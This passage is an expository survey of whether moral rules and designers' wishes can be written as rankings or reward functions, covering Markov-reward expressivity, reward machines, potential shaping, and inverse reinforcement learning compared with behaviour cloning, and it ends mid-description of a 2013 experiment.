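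Brown constructs the ranking from choices between pairs of options. One option ranks at least as high as another if it is right when only those two are available. Since there are no dilemmas, every pair is ranked. The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose it isn't, so that C ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, but A ranks strictly above C. When all three are available, dominance makes C wrong because A is available and ranks above it. If B were right, C would have to be wrong in a choice between B and C alone, but C is right in that choice. So B is wrong, and the same argument then shows that A is wrong. Nothing is then permitted, which the second condition excludes.

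This argument requires the same outcomes to appear in different choices. Brown assumes that any person could face any finite set of worlds, and admits that this is unrealistic. Anna can't choose a world in which she never existed, for example. If we consider only realistic choices, he says, there might be no two people who could ever choose the same world, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. Dominance has a similar problem. A complete description of a world includes what was on the guest's plate, so a world in which the guest chose from two slices can't also occur when the guest chose from three.

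### A utility function that fits everything

Dietrich and List consider describing outcomes as finely as possible, so that each option in each situation is a separate outcome. They then rank all the permitted outcomes above all the forbidden ones. Since no outcome can occur in two situations, no verdict can conflict with the ranking, whichever moral theory we start from. They call the result a cumbersome way of restating the original verdicts.

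The same method works for any behaviour. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does in each situation and 0 to every alternative. A walker might take an umbrella on Monday but leave it at home on Tuesday, in the same weather and with the same forecast, and would maximise utility on both days. If the walker had done the opposite, we would have assigned the utilities the other way round, and the walker would still have maximised them. These utilities can't help us predict what the walker will do on Wednesday, because we can't assign them until we know what the walker does that day.

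The utilities might direct the behaviour if a programmer stored them in a machine that always selects the action marked 1. But the programmer would first have to decide what the machine should do in every situation, so the stored table would be a policy written as a utility function, much like the advantage function when used as a reward.

Rankings rule out fewer patterns of choice as the description of an outcome gets more detailed, from the slice alone to this limiting case. Consider a guest who takes one slice from each of the four plates that offer a choice: small and medium, small and large, medium and large, and all three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice. Rankings of slices, without ties, produce only 6 of them. If the outcome also includes whether the slice was the largest on the plate, rankings produce 10, including the polite guest's. They still exclude a guest who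 takes the smaller slice from every pair and the largest from the plate of three. If the outcome includes everything on the plate, rankings can produce all 24.

Finer descriptions also introduce comparisons that we can't test by offering a choice. In the polite guest's table, a medium slice is worth 2 if the guest leaves a larger one and 0 if it is the largest. No plate can offer both outcomes, since it either has a larger slice or doesn't. Asking the guest to choose between two dinners, one with each plate, may not test the comparison either. If the way a slice was chosen is part of the outcome, a slice obtained by picking a dinner may be a different outcome from the same slice taken directly from a plate.

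We can't use Savage's method to measure the strength of these preferences either, because it requires an act that gives the guest "a medium slice, leaving a larger one" even when the plate holds no larger slice. Redescribing the outcomes lets us keep the ranking, but only by adding outcomes whose values we can't fully recover from choices.

### Which differences may count

If any difference between situations can count as a difference in outcome, no choices are inconsistent. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) illustrates this problem with a man called Maurice. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but he can avoid this by treating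 staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering as different outcomes.

Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can use his distinction if it is rational to care about having been a coward. The polite guest can reasonably care about leaving the largest slice for someone else. The walker who alternates between taking and leaving the umbrella would have to distinguish carrying it on a Monday from carrying it on a Tuesday. Unless something else differs between the days, it isn't rational to prefer either, so the walker's choices count as inconsistent. Broome's rule would also exclude the utility function that fits any behavior, because having performed an act is not in itself a reason to prefer it.

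We must then decide what it is rational to care about before we can test whether preferences are consistent. Broome used this requirement to argue against a moderate view inspired by David Hume, on which rationality requires preferences to fit together but doesn't restrict what anyone may prefer. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that his argument doesn't defeat that view. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. If this reply is right, a walker who really cares about Mondays can be consistent. An observer would need evidence of this preference beyond the choices it is meant to explain, because otherwise the observer could explain anything the walker did by attributing a suitable preference.

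Dietrich and List keep options and situations separate instead of putting the whole situation into the outcome, so the same medium slice can appear on several plates. A moral theory then specifies both which properties of an option in a situation matter and which sets of properties outweigh which others. They call a theory consequentialist only if the properties that matter belong to the options themselves, whatever the situation.

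| Theory | What its verdicts depend on besides the option |
|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | Nothing |
| Give as many people as possible what they are entitled to | What each person is entitled to in the situation |
| Never kill, even to prevent more killings | Who is choosing |
| Accept at least 80 per cent of the best available total | What else is available |
| Never take the largest slice | What else is available |

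Dietrich and List illustrate the ban on killing with a case that Bernard Williams published in 1973. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but will spare nine if Jim kills one. A theory that only counts deaths ranks "Jim kills one" and "the captain kills ten" the same way whoever is choosing. The ban also depends on whether the chooser is the killer. When Jim chooses, it forbids the first option and permits the second, but when the captain chooses, it forbids the second. Dreier and Portmore allow consequentialist theories to use such agent-related properties. The ban therefore counts as consequentialist on their definition, but the rule about cake still doesn't, because it depends on the other slices and not on who the guest is.

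Paul Hurley thinks the recipe fails for some of the standard alternatives to consequentialism, including Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics. He requires the converted theory to give the same verdicts as the original and to be a substantive form of consequentialism. Like Dietrich and List's restriction, the second requirement is meant to stop every theory from counting as consequentialist, which would happen if the definition allowed every kind of property.

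General properties let us predict choices in new situations. If the guest cares about avoiding the largest slice and otherwise prefers more cake, we can predict that the guest will take the large slice once the host adds a larger one. A list of permitted slices for each plate the guest has already seen wouldn't support that prediction.

The same approach can account for moral choices that run in a circle. In a case that Dietrich and List adapt from Larry Temkin, a person can cure one young patient of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The total gains in welfare are 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. In choices between neighbouring options, the larger total seems right. But between the first and the last, it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment. Dietrich and List add disrespect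 as a property, which the last option has only when the first is also available, and they rank any option without it above any option with it. This ranking matches all three choices between pairs, and when all three options are available, it puts saving the 10,000 first.

This works only if we limit which properties can count. Dietrich and List prove that if we allow properties such as "being this option in this situation", their method can represent every possible set of verdicts too. They exclude these properties because they consider them artificial, and suggest using only properties that are natural, simple or salient to people.

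## Rankings of behaviour that no reward function expresses

Philosophers can represent almost any rule as a ranking of outcomes by describing the outcomes in more detail. Engineers who train a machine have less freedom, because they usually take the list of states and actions as given and use *Markov* rewards, which depend only on what happens at the current step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues test the Markov version of this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows how she wants a learning agent, Bob, to behave but can influence him only by choosing his rewards. They ask whether, given a finite environment and a wish about Bob's behaviour, there is a reward function whose maximisation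 fulfils the wish.

They consider three ways Alice might specify what she wants Bob to do. She may give a *set of acceptable policies*. On the strict reading, the acceptable policies must all have the same value, and every other policy must have a lower one. On a looser reading, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Alice may instead give a *partial order on policies*, which ranks some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leaves others unranked. Or she may give a *partial order on trajectories* of a fixed length. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under twenty.

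Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal under some reward function. Alice can score the prescribed action 1 and every other action 0, as in the utility function that fits any behaviour. But Skalse and Abate think a reward function should also rank the other policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

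### Acting alike in two states

Suppose a program decides whether the walker takes the umbrella, and a friend who shares the walk needs to know in advance whether there will be an umbrella. Always taking it and never taking it are both acceptable, but making the choice depend on the sky is not. Half the mornings are cloudy whatever the walker does, so a five-day week has on average 2.5 cloudy mornings and 2.5 clear ones. Let the rewards for taking and leaving the umbrella be *a* and *b* respectively on a cloudy morning, and *c* and *d* on a clear one.

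| Policy | Acceptable? | Expected weekly return |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | Yes | 2.5(*a* + *c*) |
| Never take it | Yes | 2.5(*b* + *d*) |
| Take it only under cloud | No | 2.5(*a* + *d*) |
| Take it only under a clear sky | No | 2.5(*b* + *c*) |

The two acceptable policies together earn 2.5(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, say 5, the unacceptable policies must also total 10. Neither can earn more than 5, so each earns exactly 5 and all four policies are optimal. The looser reading fails too, because if each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the two totals would differ. Blume, Easley and Halpern's cancellation axiom rules out the same pattern of preference.

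Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which Bob must take a different action in each state. They show that no change to the discount factor or to the rule for how states follow one another would make that wish expressible. The same difficulty arises for an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. They prove that for each of the three kinds of wish, there is *some* environment in which a wish of that kind cannot be expressed. Abel and Ho later overstate this result as holding for every finite environment. In an environment with only one state, Alice can make any set of actions optimal by giving each of them a reward of 1 and all others 0.

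If "never take it" is the only unacceptable policy, a reward function can satisfy the loose reading but not the strict one. The other three policies tie only if *a* = *b* and *c* = *d*, and then the forbidden policy ties with them. A reward of 1 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it satisfies the loose reading, because the three acceptable policies score 5, 2.5 and 2.5 and the forbidden one scores 0. However, a program that maximises this reward will always take the umbrella.

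Reward functions also can't distinguish between policies that differ only in states that never occur. Suppose the walker moves to a desert where no morning is cloudy. "Never take it" and "take it only under cloud" now lead to the same days, so they earn the same return under any reward. Alice can't use a reward to ask for the second policy alone. Her wish may still be sensible, since she may care what Bob would do in an emergency that never arises in training. If even one morning in a thousand were cloudy, some reward could give the two policies different returns.

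Skalse and Abate describe a related group of tasks, which they call *modal*. For example, an agent may be told to always stay able to return to where it started. Whether the agent obeys depends on what it could have done as well as on what it did. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Alice can compute a suitable reward, or show that none exists, without trial and error. To get a policy's value, multiply the reward for each pair of state and action by the expected number of times the policy uses that pair, then add up the results. Later uses count for less if the problem discounts later rewards. The environment determines these numbers for each policy, so only the rewards are unknown, and "this policy beats that one" becomes a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues collect the inequalities into a *linear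 program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving it gives the rewards with the largest margin between the policies Alice wants to separate. If that margin is zero, as in the case of the friend on the walk, no suitable reward exists. If it is positive, the solution is a suitable reward, usually one of many.

For a set of acceptable policies, the program needs to compare them only with their *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each has eight neighbours. Two acceptable policies therefore have at most 16 policies in their fringe, out of 79 unacceptable ones. Checking the fringe is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without lowering the value at any step. A path from an unacceptable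 policy to an acceptable one must pass through a fringe policy, whose value is at least as high as the starting policy's. So if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every fringe policy, it also has a higher value than all the other unacceptable policies.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of Alice's wish, but a wish can be enormous. A full ranking for a walker who distinguishes a hundred kinds of sky would cover 2¹⁰⁰ policies, about 10³⁰. The method also requires that any number be allowed as a reward. If Alice can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether her order on policies is expressible is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

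Abel and colleagues used the method to estimate how common the failures are. They built small environments, by default with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, so that each reward counts 5 per cent less for every step of delay. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies each, and ran the linear program. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. More sets were expressible on the looser reading than on the strict one. Expressibility fell as the sets grew and as their policies became less alike. This fits the arithmetic above, since policies that differ in more states have more mixtures that must also be optimal. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a real project would run into one, because designers don't choose acceptable policies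 at random.

In a second experiment, a program learned to cross a grid of four by three cells containing a flag and a fire. It slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves at right angles to the intended direction and relied on slips to make progress. The researchers ran 50 trials of 250 ten-step episodes. With a reward from the linear program, the learner quickly settled on one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it came close to them but did not quite reach either. The designed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had to specify both policies before the linear program could produce it.

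A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two buildings with two rooms each. Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. In one building, action 1 means staying and action 2 means changing rooms, so this policy takes Bob to the first room and keeps him there. In the other building, the actions have the opposite meanings, so the same policy takes him to the second room and keeps him there. A reward that depends only on the room can produce the policy in either building, but not in both. A reward that depends on both the room and the action can produce it in both buildings by giving 1 for each prescribed action, but such a reward only copies the policy.

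### Starting from histories

Bowling and colleagues think that treating a wish as a list of policies requires too little intelligence of Bob, who would only have to carry out the policy he was given. They ask instead when a sum of rewards can represent preferences over histories. Two policies that lead to the same histories must then be equally good, which excludes the desert wish from the outset. A designer who cares what an agent would do in emergencies that never happen can reject this definition of a goal.

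Their first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to lotteries over histories. The preferences must be complete and transitive. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. *Continuity* requires that any lottery ranked between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two.

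The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns delay. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the walker gets history A, worth 4, or history B, worth 3, and an extra day worth 0.8 is added to the start of one of them. If the walker doesn't discount later days, the axiom requires the walker to be indifferent to which history gets the extra day, since the average is (0.8 + 4 + 3)/2 = 3.9 either way. With discounting, the axiom adjusts the odds of the lottery to make up for the delay. As a result, putting a step *t* before both histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(*t*) from 0 to 1. An earlier event can therefore shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it.

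The preferences of the friend on the walk reverse in this way. Taking the umbrella on a clear Tuesday is better than leaving it if the walker took it on a cloudy Monday, but worse if the walker left it on Monday. No γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 allows both preferences.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility *u* such that, for every step *t* and every history *h* that might follow it,

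*u*(*t* then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*).

The main step of the proof compares *h* with an empty history, which has a utility of 0. By the fifth axiom, the difference in utility between "*t* then *h*" and *t* alone must be γ(*t*) times the difference between *h* and the empty history. If we call the utility of *t* alone its reward, *r*(*t*), the formula follows. Applying it repeatedly to the rest of the history gives the usual discounted sum. The preferences determine the rewards up to a change of unit, and also determine the discounting, which engineers often choose for convenience.

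When the axioms hold, an algorithm by Bowling and colleagues can do the conversion using only single steps and the same step taken twice. If one dry day under the umbrella is worth 0.8 and two in a row are worth 1.52, the discount factor for such a day is 1.52/0.8 − 1 = 0.9. With two skies and two actions, the algorithm has to place only nine short histories on a scale, including the empty one, even though there are 1,024 possible five-day histories.

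If we drop the fifth axiom but keep the other four, we can still write utility as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. The fifth axiom lets us define rewards that don't depend on earlier steps.

### Adding memory to the state

Alice can often restore a Markov reward by adding the relevant part of the past to the state, much as moral philosophers add the circumstances of a choice to its outcome. For the friend on the walk, it is enough to record whether the walker took the umbrella the day before. The program then earns 1 each day for repeating yesterday's action and 0 for changing it. Over five days, "always" and "never" each earn 4, and the two policies that depend on the sky earn 2 on average. But the larger state also allows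 new policies. A walker who looks at the sky on Monday and sticks with that decision all week also earns 4, although the friend won't know on Sunday what to expect.

*Non-Markovian* rewards, which depend on earlier steps, are common in ordinary tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. Its algorithms let a learner discover what to remember. A *reward machine* is a memory that switches between a fixed number of settings when certain events occur. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a machine with one setting can express every Markov reward, and larger machines can also express some non-Markovian rewards. None can keep an unlimited count, such as how often the robot has visited a room. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025)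 extends the machines to tasks that involve counting.

Risk aversion also requires memory. Skalse and Abate compare a sure return of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the sure 5. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total return. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve, because two rewards that rank all trajectories alike must give returns that differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor.

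Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If plans are scored by their average total minus more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent can follow it only if its state includes the first reward.

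How much the state has to include depends on which comparisons matter. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen system of states. Its full-history version lets us compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. If we knew only how a person ranks plans after each past, we would need further assumptions to make that comparison, as we did to compare the husband's utilities between states.

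A larger state usually slows learning. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, measure the slowdown by *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. With horizon H, O observations, A actions, Q memory settings and T steps of experience, a standard algorithm that treats every combination of observation and memory as a separate state has regret of at least order √(HQOAT). The average loss per step then scales with √(Q/T), so a memory with 100 settings may require 100 times as much experience as one with a single setting to reach the same average loss.

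The designer can avoid most of this extra regret by telling the learner how the memory works. The learner then has to discover only how its actions change what it observes, and can calculate how the memory will change. Lin and Zhang's algorithm uses this knowledge and, given enough experience, has a regret of about √(HOAT), without the factor Q. Their method allows for chance events, such as a 20 per cent chance that a warehouse robot's item isn't ready. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives a bound for random machines in which the terms for observations and memory are added instead of multiplied.

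Lin and Zhang also consider rewards that can depend on the past in any way. The number of exploratory runs their method needs grows with powers of O, A and H, not with the number of possible histories, which can be extremely large. But they assume that the learner can then compute a nearly optimal policy from the data. For an arbitrary reward over histories, that computation may be harder than collecting the data.

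### Several rewards at once

Alice could instead keep the original states and give Bob several rewards, each with a minimum he must reach. Miura (2023) solves Abel and colleagues' two-state example this way in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, and the same idea works for the walk. The first reward is 1 for taking the umbrella under cloud or leaving it under a clear sky, and 0 otherwise. The second is the negative of the first. Over a week, "always" and "never" both earn 2.5 of the first reward, "only under cloud" earns 5, and "only under a clear sky" earns 0. Requiring at least 1 of the first reward rules out "only under a clear sky", and requiring at least −4 of the second rules out "only under cloud", which leaves the two acceptable policies.

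Miura proves that for any set of policies with one fixed action per state, some list of rewards and minimums picks out that set, as long as no unacceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an acceptable one does. The list never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. With two acceptable policies among 81, that could still mean 79 rewards, which is as long as a list of the policies to avoid. The minimums may also admit random policies that Alice doesn't want. A walker who tosses a coin every morning earns 2.5 of the first reward and passes both tests, though the friend could not predict at all whether the walker would take the umbrella.

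If Alice combines several rewards by taking a weighted sum, the result is a single reward, so having several lets her express nothing new. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can't reproduce any other way of combining them if it must rank all policies correctly. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising the lowest of several returns, or of maximising one return once another has reached a required minimum.

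Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with minimums to the independence axiom. Suppose we allow at most a 10 per cent risk of a soaking. Plan A is safe and worth 1. Plan B is worth 2 but carries a 20 per cent risk, so we must choose A. If we mix each plan equally with staying at home, which is safe and worth 0, the mixture with A is worth 0.5 and the mixture with B is worth 1. The mixture with B carries a 10 per cent risk, which is within the limit, so we should choose it.

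Rewards in strict order of priority satisfy independence and violate only continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no benefit could justify any added chance of it. Savage's P6 excludes such outcomes. If preferences over the safe outcomes satisfy the usual axioms, two numbers are enough to represent the whole ranking. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe and, only if these are equal, compares the expected utilities of the safe outcomes.

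With suitable discounting, such an agent always has a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal from every starting point. An agent with minimums may have to randomise, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. Shakerinava and colleagues think strict priority is appropriate only where no trade-off is acceptable, and note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

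*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies each can express. Reward machines, long-run average rewards and formulas of temporal logic can each express something the other two can't. A few very general methods can express everything the rest can, but the researchers suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise them in general. Markov rewards remain standard largely because, as Abel and Ho point out, they suit *dynamic programming*, which finds the best policy by breaking a long problem into single steps.

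## Copying an expert's actions or estimating the expert's reward

Alice knew which policies she wanted and looked for a reward that would produce them. Many designers can't write down a policy or a reward, but they know someone who does the task well. A good driver finds it much easier to demonstrate driving than to list everything that matters on the road and how much each thing counts. A program can learn from such demonstrations in two ways. In *behaviour cloning*, it learns to predict which action the expert takes in each state, then takes that action itself. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it estimates a reward function that would explain the expert's actions, then searches for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible.

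Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the second approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They preferred it because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The walker's three utilities, for example, still led to the right choice after the move to a drier town. But the claim depends on the learner having found the expert's actual reward, and Ng and Russell also show that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

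### The rewards that fit a policy

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let "action 1" stand for whatever the expert does in each state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, P_a the same table for another action a, R the list of rewards, γ the discount factor and I the identity matrix. Ng and Russell proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, every entry of

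(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is zero or more. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the principle that a policy is optimal if no change to a single action would improve it. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state to someone who follows the expert's policy. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the action, so it cancels out. What remains is a comparison of next states: the expert's action must lead to one that is at least as valuable, on average, as the one any other action leads to.

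For example, suppose a robot can go to either of two rooms at each step, and the expert always chooses the first. The condition then reduces to r₁ ≥ r₂, meaning the first room's reward must be at least as high as the second's. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1,000 and 999. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because any behaviour is optimal when the reward is the same everywhere.

Ng and Russell choose among these rewards by looking for one that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also subtract a penalty for large rewards, which tends to leave most states with a reward of zero. A linear program can find the answer, as in Alice's case. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and there is no penalty, the two rooms get 1 and −1. The method produces a single reward, but the expert's behaviour fits 1 and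 0 equally well.

Another source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s, except that states where the run ends get zero, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. This never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose the walker is going from home to the office, along the main road or through a café. The main road has a reward of 5, the road to the café 1, and the walk from the café to the office 6. The discount factor is 0.9, and Φ is 2 at home, 10 at the café and 0 at the office.

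| Move | Original reward | 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office by the main road | 5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Home to café | 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 8 |
| Café to office | 6 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |

With the original rewards, the café route earns 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the main road earns 5. With the new ones, the café route earns 8 + 0.9 × (−4) = 4.4 and the main road earns 3. Both totals have dropped by 2, the potential at home, so the café route is still better by 1.4. The café's own potential makes no difference, because the walker gains 0.9 × 10 on arriving and loses 10, also discounted by 0.9, on leaving. But the walker's tastes look very different under the two reward functions. The best part of the trip is the walk from the café to the office under the original rewards, whereas under the new ones the walker likes reaching the café and dislikes leaving it.

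Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. They also proved that no other change, apart from a positive linear transformation, is guaranteed to do this unless we know more about the environment. They studied shaping because engineers often add extra rewards to guide a slow learner towards its goal. Suppose an engineer gave the walker a bonus of 8 for every arrival at the café and took nothing away on departure. A walker who could turn back might then go back and forth between home and the café and never get to work. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

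### How much each kind of observation reveals

More data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity, because the competing rewards all predict the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out what a learner still wouldn't know after unlimited observation. They let the reward for a step depend on the state, the action and the next state.

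| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Runs of a perfect expert | The same, and almost any change in states the expert never visits, provided it doesn't make them worth visiting |
| How often a noisy expert takes each action | Shaping, and changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same |
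| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Changes to the reward for impossible moves |

The table implies that a noisy expert reveals more than a perfect one. Many algorithms assume that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. If we set the parameter that controls the noise to 1, a walker for whom the café route is better by 1.4 takes the main road on about 20 per cent of mornings. Doubling all the rewards would raise the gap to 2.8 and lower the share to about 6 per cent. A perfect walker would take the café route every morning in both cases, so only the noisy walker's lapses show how much better that route is. But an observer who doesn't know how noisy the walker is can't tell whether the preferences are strong and the choices very noisy, or the preferences are weak and the choices less noisy.

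The ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining rewards lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the expert acted. A program that will only work in that environment can use the shaped rewards for the café as safely as the original ones. It could also copy the expert without estimating a reward.

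### Experts who make systematic mistakes

These results assume that the learner knows how the expert chooses actions given a reward. But people make mistakes, and many of these follow a pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns that reward into a policy. The paper then examines whether an observer who knows the policy exactly can recover both the reward function and the planner.

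The observer can't infer the reward from the policy alone, because any reward fits any policy if we pair it with a suitable planner. Suppose a walker never carries an umbrella and often gets soaked. The walker may hate the rain and be far too optimistic about the weather, or may judge the weather well and enjoy getting wet. This resembles the earlier problem, in which different pairs of beliefs and utilities explained the same choices, but here the observer is unsure about the whole process of choosing.

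Some explanations fit every possible policy. The walker might value nothing and follow a fixed routine. They might get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always take the action with the highest immediate reward, or get −1 for whatever they do and always take the action with the lowest.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the ones above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy is enough to compute it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the explanations above adds only a few lines to the policy's program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length and leaves the behaviour unchanged, because someone who skilfully pursues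 what they like acts exactly like someone who likes the opposite and is as bad as possible at getting it.

A realistic explanation needs far more information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to specify how large the effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to identify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's bets in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

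The argument is weaker here than in its earlier steps. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting examples, that realistic explanations are highly complex. But the basic point about planners doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it implies that for any policy a learner adopts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss. Observing the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem, since the reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour in all of them.

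People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and how they go wrong, and that they could not have learned these assumptions by observing behaviour. A program needs such assumptions too. If it assumes that lapses are random, it will wrongly conclude that the optimistic walker doesn't mind rain. A program that copies the walker doesn't have to decide whether the walker is optimistic or doesn't mind rain, but it will repeat the walker's mistakes.

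### The 2013 comparison

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked directly whether it is worth estimating a reward. They began with theory. A copying program can treat its task as classification, sorting states by the action the expert takes in them. Let ε be the share of cases in which the program picks a different action from the expert. Piot and colleagues proved that the program's average loss, compared with the expert, is at most

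2C‖R‖ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the largest reward. C measures how well the states in the data match those the expert visits over time, and it equals 1 when they match exactly. The proof adds up the reward lost to mistakes. The long-run value of any state lies between −‖R‖/(1 − γ) and ‖R‖/(1 − γ), so one wrong action can lose at most 2‖R‖/(1 − γ). The program may make a mistake at every step, and the discount weights over all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying this sum by the maximum loss per mistake gives the bound.

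The bound is cautious. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1 in magnitude, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a bound of 2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200. No two policies in such a problem can differ in value by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when the error rate is below 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it limits the loss to 20.

Piot and colleagues compared it with the only similar bound they knew of for a method that estimates rewards. The method, SCIRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It estimates how much of each feature the expert will meet after each action, and then looks for weights that make the expert's actions score highest. Its bound is

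C′/(1 − γ) × [2‖R̂‖ε/(1 − γ) + ε′],

where R̂ is the estimated reward. The first term in the brackets leads to the same expression as for copying. The second, ε′, comes from errors in estimating what the expert will meet. C′ can be larger than 1 even when the data match the states the expert visits. The bound also measures the loss by the estimated reward, although what matters is the expert's real one. Piot and colleagues concluded that, as far as the theory went, estimating a reward only added errors. A worse guarantee doesn't prove worse performance, though, so they also ran experiments.

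They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led to one of 2 to 5 possible next states, and the discount factor was 0.99. The expert followed an optimal policy computed for each problem. In each trial, the learners saw a single run of the expert, lasting 50 to 500 steps. The researchers repeated each test with 100 different runs per problem, so every average covers 10,000 trials. They measured the share of the expert's value that each learner failed to achieve.

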